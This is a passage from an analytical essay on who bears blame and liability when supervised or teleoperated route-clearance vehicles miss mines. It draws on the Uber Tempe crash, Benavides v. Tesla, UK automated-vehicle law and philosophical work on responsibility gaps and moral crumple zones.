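In the earlier 20-kilometre example, lowering the alarm threshold caught, on average, 0.7 more of the 10 devices but produced 300 more false alarms. At 10 minutes each, the false alarms take 50 hours to check, or about 71 hours for each extra device flagged. An army that needs the road by noon doesn't have that much time, but a demining organisation that is about to let families farm the land would struggle to argue that 71 hours is unreasonable.

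Under the standard on mechanical demining, organisations should also test a machine in conditions like those where it will work. The results help determine how much searching must follow. After a remotely controlled flail, deminers might search with detectors or dogs. A supervised search vehicle would need the same testing and follow-up. On ground where its radar finds only 30 percent of targets, relying on it alone would almost certainly not count as reasonable effort, even with an attentive supervisor.

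After clearance, the organisation hands over the land and its records, and the national authority accepts the land. Liability for any remaining mine then usually passes to the state, provided that the organisation followed the standards. Without this rule, a charity could face claims decades later over a field it had cleared properly, and few would agree to do the work. The state is also the only party likely to still exist by then. Whether an injured farmer receives any compensation depends on the country's law and budget.

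Route clearance has no real equivalent to the handover of cleared land in demining. The army that searches a road usually also decides to use it, and an unguarded road counts as uncleared again almost at once, so there is no lasting cleared status to hand over.

The control method affects what evidence an organisation needs to satisfy the proviso about following the standards. If a mine explodes on released land, the organisation may have to show how it searched that spot. It would need the screen recording and the operator's training record for a teleoperated vehicle, or the software version, the threshold and tests from similar soil for a supervised one. An organisation that has lost this evidence may be unable to prove that liability passed to the state, even if it did everything right.

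## How road-vehicle law and courts treat remote drivers and supervisors

Civilian road crashes have led to court cases about people who were supervising a vehicle when it failed to respond to a hazard. Route clearance has no such cases, but the supervisor's job is fairly similar. She watches software that usually works and has to step in when it doesn't, often without a prompt. Courts also face the same choice of whether to blame her, her employer or whoever designed the software.

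Much else doesn't carry over to route clearance. The crashes happened on public roads under traffic law, the victims were civilians who could sue, and the hazards were in plain view, not hidden by an enemy. The cars also hit their victims directly, whereas a search vehicle can drive without fault over a mine and not set it off, and the mine then injures someone in a later truck.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

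On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. This table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

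| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Its response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
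| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. An officer who raises a mine detector's alarm threshold makes a similar trade-off. The engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while their software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

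Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. In-car video shows that she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's work tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction. A supervisor who says she was checking the map would need the same kind of log to support that claim.

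According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. An investigator could make a similar estimate for loose soil visible on a video feed, but not for a buried mine that left no visible sign.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

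This ranking isn't a legal judgment. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

### Why only the driver faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In her letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told NPR that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" (Stanford CIS, *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*).

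One plausible explanation is that the case against Vasquez was much simpler. Her primary task was to monitor the road and the software, and a camera had recorded her neglecting it. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to prove that a series of decisions about braking, staffing and oversight amounted to a crime, when several of them had technical or commercial reasons.

Polk returned the question of charging Vasquez to the local prosecutors. She also recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", because the crash video probably wasn't accurate. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the video showed. This would be less of a problem with a remote operator, who sees the road only on a screen, because a recording of the screen shows what she could see.

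Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She could have gone to prison for eight years, according to New Mobility News' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which requires recklessness, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

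No criminal or civil jury weighed her conduct against Uber's, because she pleaded guilty and Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami divided the fault in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

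In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Punitive damages of $200 million brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee wasn't a defendant in the trial and won't pay his share under the verdict (The Express Tribune, 2025).

Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps the punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would make the total about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of the whole $129 million, according to Michigan Public (2025).

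It mattered a great deal that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, since most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing. A truck driver who hits a missed mine is in the same position as Benavides and Angulo, because he had no part in the search.

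The plaintiffs argued that the car should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. An injured truck driver could similarly argue that a supervised search vehicle's software should have refused to run on soil where nobody had tested the detector, halted the vehicle when the supervisor stopped looking at the video, or used a lower alarm threshold.

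The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there. The second objection is serious, and it also applies to lowering a mine detector's alarm threshold.

The brief also stresses that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. In this he resembles a remote operator who commands her vehicle forward. A supervisor who fails to intervene hasn't overridden anything, so a jury might give the maker of a supervised vehicle a larger share of the fault.

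In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The victims' side argues that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla maintains that his recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). The court seems not to have ruled by early December, so it may still overturn the division of fault.

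### Who counts as a driver in Britain

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility before crashes happen. Each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company that is responsible for how it drives itself. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives while it is driving itself. That person must still respond to a take-over request, and becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover has run out. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which is an organisation rather than an individual.

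The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold what it should disclose. Much of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

This protection applies only while the vehicle is travelling autonomously. A vehicle meets that test only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. If its safety depends on a supervisor watching it and stopping it in time, British law treats the software as driver assistance and the supervisor as the driver. Autopilot would count as driver assistance.

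The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, defines a remote driver in *Remote Driving* (2023) as someone outside the vehicle who steers, brakes, accelerates, or monitors the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to "immediate and safety critical intervention". Anyone who does one of these things is responsible for the whole driving task.

A remote assistant, by contrast, only gives the vehicle information or advice. In the commission's example, a vehicle stops in front of an object it can't identify and alerts the assistant, who sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A supervisor who dismisses an alarm from a mine detector does almost the same thing.

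The table combines the Act with the commission's proposals, which are advice and not law.

| Person at the screen | Legal status | Who answers for the driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator who controls every movement | Driver | The operator, with a new defence; her organisation for what she couldn't know or control |
| Supervisor who watches and must stop the vehicle in an emergency | Driver | The same |
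| Supervisor who only answers take-over requests with advice | Assistant | The company behind the self-driving vehicle |

British law distinguishes supervision from teleoperation, but it treats many supervisors as drivers, as it does teleoperators. The commission admits that the boundary is hard to draw. An assistant who tells a vehicle to find a safe place to stop isn't driving, but one who makes it brake in its lane is. A route clearance supervisor would usually want the vehicle to brake before it reaches the suspicious spot, so she would probably count as a driver.

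An army could use this boundary when it writes a supervisor's duties. If she is ordered only to answer alarms, whoever approved the software is clearly responsible when it fails to flag a mine. But the army would also lose the chance that she notices the mine herself. A road vehicle may drive unmonitored only if it is safe enough without a supervisor. A search vehicle would need an equivalent test of how well it detects mines, on the kind of ground where the army plans to use it.

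### Protecting the remote driver

The commission thought existing criminal law could be unfair to remote drivers, who may have little control over a lost connection, a broken sensor or a badly designed workstation. It proposed a defence for those who work for a licensed organisation. A court would ask what a competent and careful driver would have noticed or done in the same circumstances, including the same workstation and signal.

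Suppose a teleoperator's picture freezes for three seconds and the vehicle passes a patch of loose soil. If a careful operator would have had no warning and no time to stop, the defence would protect the operator from a driving charge. If the picture had been freezing all morning, the court would ask whether a careful operator would have kept going. The regulator could then investigate the organisation, which the operator's defence would not protect.

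To get a licence, an organisation would have to make a safety case covering the network, what the vehicle does when the link fails, the workstation, and staff training and rest periods. The commission would also ban remote driving from abroad, because British police couldn't breathalyse the driver and inspectors couldn't visit the control centre. An army that hires a contractor to supervise its vehicles from another country could have similar trouble investigating a missed hazard.

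The commission wants organisations to keep basic data for at least 39 months. Even full video of daily 12-hour searches, recorded at the data rate the Idaho laboratory's robot used, would take up only about 19 terabytes over that time.

Victims wouldn't have to prove fault. The organisation's insurer would pay them first and could then recover the money from whoever was liable. The commission reasoned that an injured person can't be expected to untangle a dispute between the driver, the network provider and the software developer.

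### Which result a missed bomb would resemble

If a supervisor were watching a television show when her vehicle passed a visible hazard, the result would probably resemble Vasquez's, with a charge of dereliction of duty instead of endangerment. The culvert case is harder because the map that covered the supervisor's camera feed was at least part of her work, and an officer had raised the alarm threshold. If prosecutors followed the Arizona pattern, they would focus mainly on the supervisor. A jury like the one in Miami could divide the fault among the supervisor, the officer, and the company that designed a display on which the map could cover the camera feed.

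The military immunities make that second result unlikely because they generally leave an injured American soldier with only the manufacturer to sue. Suppose the soldier's losses were $1 million and a jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to the manufacturer, as in Miami, and the rest to the Army and its soldiers. Under a rule that makes each party pay only its own share, the soldier could collect at most $330,000 in compensation, and nothing if the manufacturer's defence under *Boyle* succeeded.

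With most civil claims unavailable, military discipline and criminal law play a larger part in assigning responsibility. They deal mainly with individuals, and the individual whose lapse is easiest to prove is often the person watching the screen, a position critics call a "moral crumple zone". For an American military search vehicle, the Uber case is therefore probably the better guide to who would be punished, although the reasoning in *Benavides* fits the causes of a missed bomb better.

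The British rules would need changes to cover a missed bomb. They cover how a vehicle drives on roads in Great Britain, and the existing insurance law for automated vehicles applies to an accident that a vehicle causes "when driving itself". A truck that hits a mine five hours after the search vehicle has passed would probably fall outside that wording. Paying victims without proof of fault would still be a useful principle, especially for local civilians, who have no equivalent of a soldier's disability benefits.

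## Whether the operator deserves the blame

A supervisor may not deserve blame even if a court-martial convicts her or a jury assigns her a share of the fault. Philosophers generally hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing.

Under teleoperation, the operator clearly controls the vehicle's movement, but she may not know about a hazard in its path. If the camera never showed the loose soil over a mine, she could not have told that patch from the rest of the road. But ignorance excuses her only if it wasn't her own fault. If she keeps driving after her picture freezes, her ignorance of the mine is her own fault, because she knows she can't see the road.

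A supervisor may have neither control nor knowledge when the vehicle reaches a mine. She has a stop button, but if the software raises no alarm and the mine leaves no visible sign, she doesn't know when to press it, so the button gives her no real control. Even when there is a sign, she may be less alert after hours of uneventful video. She usually had more control earlier, for example when she chose which displays to keep open, so any blame she deserves may be for something she did before the vehicle reached the mine.

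*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person "in the loop" of an armed robot can still have too little information, too few options or too poor an understanding of the machine to control what it does. It adds that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that blames someone who lacked these may treat her unfairly and struggle to convict her.

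### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers conclude that nobody deserves blame for some machine errors. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel, gave the problem its name. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But if the machine learns its behaviour, Matthias argued, neither of them can predict what it will do, even in principle, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

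In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and asks whom to try for the crime. The designers built the machine to act in ways they hadn't scripted. The commander who sent it is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because somebody must be responsible for the killings in a war.

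This account applies only partly to detection software. Nobody can predict which mine a neural network will miss next, but engineers can bury test mines and estimate how often it misses them. An official who approves a detector that misses one mine in ten can foresee that trucks may hit mines it missed. A person also decides when to install a new version. If the detector fails on a kind of soil where nobody tested it, the failure was unpredictable mainly because nobody ran the test. The remaining gap covers misses that no reasonable test would have predicted, perhaps of a type of bomb that nobody had seen before.

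Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a machine's partial independence protects the people who send it. They compare it to a child soldier. A warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, even though the children make some of their own decisions. An army that gave a half-tested detector the job of searching a road would be negligent for a similar reason, since it would have entrusted a dangerous task to something that wasn't competent to do it. (*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons aren't morally problematic in principle.)

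The comparison with child soldiers is less helpful if the army tested the detector thoroughly, found it better than its soldiers and used it as intended.

### Misses that may be nobody's fault

For well-tested machines, Simpson and Müller ask how reliable a system has to be, and they call this required reliability its tolerance level. An engineer builds a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If it collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame. If somebody drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. But if a properly built bridge collapses after the kind of rainfall that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have taken resources from better uses.

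A single bad outcome can't show whether a drug met the required standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that an anti-malarial may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. Checking this requires data from many patients.

A mine detector can miss mines even when nobody has done a bad job. A detector that meets a reasonable requirement to find 90 percent of mines will still miss two or more out of ten about a quarter of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

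This reasoning excuses people only if the required level was high enough. An army that demanded only 60 percent because it was in a hurry could meet its own standard and still be to blame. A commander who used the detector on soil outside its tested range would be like the driver of the overweight truck.

Someone may owe compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller accept that a drug company might have to pay a patient who suffers a known side effect, although it was justified in selling the drug. An army could likewise pay an injured driver without looking for a culprit, as it already does through disability benefits.

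### Killing people and failing to find a bomb

Much of this debate concerns machines that kill, whereas a search vehicle that misses a bomb has failed to protect somebody from another person's attack. This difference considerably weakens Sparrow's argument. In his example, nobody can be put on trial for the deaths of surrendering soldiers, but the truck driver's family can blame whoever buried the bomb, even if the army never catches that person. The army therefore doesn't have to find a guilty person on its own side for every enemy bomb it overlooks.

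The army owes the driver a careful search, because he entered the road after the army's commander had declared it clear. Whatever the bomber did, the driver's family can reasonably ask how the army searched the spot where the bomb was and who relied on the result.

Simpson and Müller's rule about imposing risks also applies fairly well. They argue that armed robots must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. A UGV protects the clearance patrol, but if it misses more bombs than a crewed patrol would, it shifts risk from the patrol to the drivers behind it.

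In the 20-kilometre example, the supervised vehicle missed 1.45 bombs on average when its software flagged 90 percent of them, and 3.6 when it flagged 67.5 percent. If a crewed patrol would have missed two, drivers on the road have good reason to accept the vehicle when it misses 1.45 and to object when it misses 3.6. Military drivers might still accept some extra risk to spare the soldiers in the patrol, but local civilians have much less reason to.

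### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the supervisor for a miss even when it is nobody's fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argues that the human similarly protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

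One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators, and a misleading reading led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on what the control room showed them. A remote operator whose camera is too low to show the roadside is in much the same position.

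Elish finds a subtler version of the problem in how regulators certify aircraft autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so when that interaction causes a crash, the pilot seems to be the only part of the system that failed. Elish discusses this alongside the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board.

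A contract for detection software could have the same effect. If it requires the software to flag 90 percent of mines, missing one of the other 10 percent doesn't count as a malfunction. The supervisor, whose job was to catch the mines the software missed, then seems to be the only one who failed.

However, people don't always blame the nearest human. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display led technicians to believe that it hadn't delivered the dose, so they gave it again. Numerous lawsuits against the manufacturer followed. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault unless a patient reported pain, and that when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced them to the software.

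A missed mine that left no visible sign is closer to the Therac-25 case, at least if somebody examines the radar data before the army announces a cause. If the recording shows loose soil, the incident is closer to Three Mile Island, because everyone who watches will see a warning that the supervisor missed.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. The idea also doesn't excuse every operator. The safety driver in the Uber crash had little control over the software, but her phone was streaming a television show.

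### Control without steering

An army could avoid some unfair blame by designing the system so that somebody really controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this "meaningful human control" and set two conditions for it. They base the conditions on a theory of free will in which people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have rational control over them.

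Under their tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under their tracing condition, its actions must always be traceable to at least one human involved in designing or operating it.

A vehicle can meet both conditions while software steers it. The Husky keeps to its waypoints instead of swerving around obstacles, which fits the reason for the search. A teleoperated vehicle obeys every command but can still fail the tracking condition. If the operator's picture leaves out the loose soil, neither she nor the vehicle can respond to the most important fact on the road.

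The alarm threshold is a harder case, because people have conflicting reasons for setting it. An officer who raises it so that the road can open by noon makes the vehicle less likely to flag a real hazard. That choice may be defensible, but whoever makes it should understand the risk.

In the culvert case, the change log shows which engineer officer raised the threshold. That isn't enough to hold her responsible, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a person has meaningful control over a machine whose real capabilities she can't appreciate. If the officer had seen how many more mines the software would miss at the new setting, the miss can be traced to someone who understood the choice. If nobody had run that test, the army should ask why it let an officer change the setting without one.

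An army might also try to meet the tracing condition by making the supervisor sign an hourly statement that she has checked the software's work. Every miss would then be traceable to a person, but often to one who couldn't have prevented it.

### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a human contributes to decisions that she makes with a machine. They are engineers at Tel Aviv University, and their measure covers only causal responsibility. For a simple alarm, the formula is:

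human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the human's action, such as reporting a hazard or letting the vehicle continue. Y is the software's action, either raising an alarm or staying silent. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. If someone takes an action with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

H(X) measures how uncertain an observer is about the human's action, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain the observer remains, on average, after learning whether the alarm sounded. The human's share is zero if the observer can predict her action exactly from the alarm, and 100 percent if the alarm doesn't help predict it at all.

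Suppose the software checks 100 patches of ground and raises an alarm on 20. The supervisor reports hazards at 10 of these and lets the vehicle drive over the other 10. She reports 10 patches in 100, so H(X) is 0.469 bits. On the 80 patches without an alarm, her action is certain, which gives 0 bits. On the 20 with an alarm, she is equally likely to report or dismiss it, which gives 1 bit. The average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, so her share is 0.2 ÷ 0.469, or 43 percent.

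| What the supervisor does | H(X\|Y) | H(X) | Her share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports all 20 alarms and nothing else | 0 | 0.722 | 0% |
| Reports 10 of the 20 alarms and nothing else | 0.200 | 0.469 | 43% |
| Reports 10 of the 20 alarms and 2 silent patches | 0.335 | 0.529 | 63% |
| Takes no account of the alarms | Same as H(X) | Depends on what she reports | 100% |

Reporting only two silent patches raises her share by 20 percentage points. By the same logic, a remote operator with no detection software has a share of 100 percent.

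The share doesn't measure blame, however. A supervisor who answered each alarm by tossing a coin would score the same 43 percent as one who picked out exactly the 10 real hazards. One who fell asleep and left everything to the software would score zero but might deserve a good deal of blame.

Douer and Meyer also found that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, because either can make the final decision. Their model ignores time, though, and a supervised vehicle keeps moving while its supervisor decides what to do.

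The formula predicts how much a perfectly rational person would contribute. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested it on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, and a red or green light showed how the software had classified it. Some students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart. With an accurate light, a rational inspector in their position would have relied on it heavily and had a share of 12 percent. These students' actual share was 46 percent, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. In the other three combinations of student and light, the measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction.

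A supervisor may make the same mistake if she overrules a good detector because of what she thinks she sees in a blurred picture. She would contribute more to the decision but probably find fewer mines.

### Judging a single decision

An average share of responsibility can't show who caused a particular miss. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer propose two further measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human, and the other rates how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. They mention the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned in 2011 after the bank failed to act on a warning from its own systems about a trader who lost over $2 billion. They ask whether people should always lose their jobs for ignoring a warning.

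In the paper's worked example, one object in five is a real target. An alarm sounds, which alone would make a target 72 percent likely. The human's own observation alone would make it 1 percent likely. Combined, they make it about 8 percent likely. By the paper's measure, the human supplied 79 percent of the information, and it was fully reasonable for her to dismiss the alarm, even though the target was real.

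That verdict depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example, a miss is only twice as bad. If the other values stay the same, dismissing the alarm stops being the better choice once a miss is more than 22 times as bad. A missed mine can kill a truck's crew, while a false alarm might waste 10 minutes, so a supervisor who thinks there is an 8 percent chance of a mine should almost always have somebody check.

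The measure of reasonableness is also based only on the information the human had. In the culvert case, the supervisor had a map in front of her and no alarm. In the 20-kilometre example, only about one in 1,900 of the 10-metre stretches that raise no alarm hides a bomb. If her road was similar, letting the vehicle continue was reasonable given what she knew. Whether she should have been looking at the camera instead is a separate question that matters more for blame.

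### How people assign blame

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested how responsible people feel for what a UGV does. Thirty-three participants watched simulated supply runs in which a drone flew about 10 seconds ahead of the vehicle. In one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and asked the participant whether to continue or hand over control. In the other, it made every decision itself and the participant couldn't intervene.

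Felt responsibility averaged 3.85 out of 7 when the vehicle prompted for decisions and 2.94 when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. Mental workload didn't differ significantly, at 6.27 and 6.46 respectively on a 20-point scale. Take-over requests may therefore make a supervisor feel more responsible with little extra effort.

The experiment tested logistics driving rather than a search for bombs, and the participants weren't really supervisors because they couldn't intervene. Each scene also ended right after the decision, so no participant had to deal with a bad outcome.

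A person can also feel responsible without understanding the system. Two participants told Andersson and Othman afterwards that they had thought the drone was following the vehicle, although the introduction had explained that it flew ahead.

People may judge the human more harshly than the machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a paper published in 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some of the cars, two drivers shared control, and each could be a human or a machine. When one driver intervened unnecessarily and caused the death, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when one driver made an error and the other failed to correct it, they consistently blamed the machine less than the human.

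Missing a mine under visibly loose soil resembles failing to correct an error, so people would probably blame the supervisor more than the software. The finding may not apply to a mine that left no visible sign, because then the supervisor made no comparable error.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews newer studies showing that people also blame others. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Other research found that people assign some responsibility even to the occupants of fully automated vehicles, who have no direct control, partly because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm. These results are compatible, since people can blame a company more and still hold the occupant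 partly responsible.

The members of a court-martial may share these habits, but they could partly correct for them by asking what each person involved could have changed, and what that person knew or had time to find out. In the culvert case, the supervisor had 18 seconds and no alarm, while the officer who raised the threshold had time to ask for test results. The officer had the better opportunity to prevent the miss, although the higher threshold may have been a sensible choice.
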